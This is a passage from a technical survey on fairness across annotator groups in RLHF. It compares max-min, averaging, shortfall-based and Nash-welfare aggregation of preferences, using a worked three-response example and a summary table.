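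Worst-case training is harder to apply with newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimization, which normalizes rewards among several responses to a prompt. The responses' advantages then add up to zero under any reward model, so the worst-case total is always zero and training cannot improve it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this by taking the worst case separately for each response, which is stricter than using one worst-case reward model for all of them. A response with a positive advantage gets the lowest value that any reward model close to the trained one would assign, and a response with a negative advantage gets the highest. This weakens the signal from responses whose value is uncertain.

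### Comparing one group's scores with another's

Max-min training compares scores between groups, which preference data alone can't support. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose the fit adds 1 to all of group 1's scores. A now scores 2 and 0, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 1.6 and 0.6. Max-min would switch from C to B, the response that group 1 likes least. The weighted average would still pick A, because the constant raises all three averages equally.

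Mukherjee and colleagues' theory has a related gap. They state that the worst-off group is the one whose own best model is the most random, and use this to estimate how much data it takes to identify that group. But adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group scores lowest without changing any group's best model, so the statement can hold only if something else fixes each group's zero point.

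Averaging has a milder version of the problem, because it needs the groups' scores to share a unit but not a zero point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who choose more consistently get larger score gaps, so their group counts for more in the average.

One answer is to measure how far each group's score falls below the score of its best response. With both the original and the shifted scores, C leaves each group 0.4 short, while A and B each leave one group 1 short, so minimizing the largest shortfall picks C. But the developer has to estimate the best score each group could get, and a group whose scores are on a larger scale still has more influence.

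Using shortfalls also helps when no response scores well with some group. Suppose 0.1% of users score A, B and C at 0.1, and a useless response U scores 0.2 with everyone. Max-min would pick U, which lowers everyone else's score from 0.6 to 0.2 to raise a tiny group's score by 0.1. C is still the best choice when measured by shortfall, since that group loses only 0.1 under it.

The DPO loss that Ramesh and colleagues use depends only on differences between scores, so the constants cancel. Noisy labels create another problem. If a group's members agree on each pair 60% of the time, its loss can't fall below 0.673, while a group whose members agree 90% of the time could reach 0.325. The adversary would put no weight on the second group until its loss rose above 0.673, which is close to the 0.693 loss of a model that guesses at random. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would fix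 this, if the developer could estimate it.

### Knowing the groups

Who counts as worst off depends on how the developer divides people. Treating India as one group hides differences between regions and age groups, but finer divisions leave less data for each group. Inferring groups from people's choices avoids deciding in advance which traits matter, but the developer still has to choose the number of groups, and the resulting groups may not match any population that people recognize.

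Progress on this has been limited. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes that averaging systematically underserves minority groups, but leaves adaptive clustering and tests on production data to future work. Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness across groups. The 2026 survey for economists, however, describes some of the work linking such methods to social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". That description fits the experiments better because they mostly use small models and simulated annotators.

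### Between the average and the minimum

In the example, choosing C over A lowers the scores of 90 people out of 100 by 0.4 each and raises the scores of the other ten by 0.6 each, so the average falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents the classic case for the average, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

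Max-min violates the second half of the first condition. Without C, it rates A and B equally, because each leaves one group at 0, but it prefers a coin toss between them. Under expected utility, someone indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them. A defender of max-min can reply that the coin toss is fairer, and that a rule for one person's gambles shouldn't decide how to divide benefits among many people. This seems reasonable, but it is a better argument for caring about fairness than for ignoring everyone except the worst off.

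Several rules lie between the two. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists the average minus a penalty for inequality, and Nash welfare, which replaces the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the average loss, with weight 1 − χ, and the worst group's loss, with weight χ. The table applies three of these rules and a minimum score to the example, with groups weighted by size and no KL penalty.

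| Rule | Best choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Nash welfare | A 75% of the time, C 25% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Highest average with every group at 0.3 or more | A and C half the time each | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Max-min | C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the mixture with χ is applied to scores instead of losses, it selects A when χ is below one third and C when χ is above one third. The result can therefore be as sensitive to χ as to any other fixed weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

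Multiplying all of one group's scores by a constant doesn't change which option maximizes Nash welfare, so the groups need no common unit. The scores must, however, be positive and have a meaningful zero. Scoring each group by its gain over the reference model would meet both requirements, provided every group gains. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash or max-min welfare into reward modelling. *GTAlign* (2025) uses a geometric mean as its training objective, but the two parties are the user and the assistant, not groups of annotators.

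Requiring a minimum score for each group gives a constrained problem like Safe RLHF's, with a floor for each group in place of the cost budget. Latham and Moharrami's offline method has this form, with one protected group. The multiplier again gives the rate at which the average score falls as a floor rises. At a floor of 0.3, raising group 2's score by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.05.
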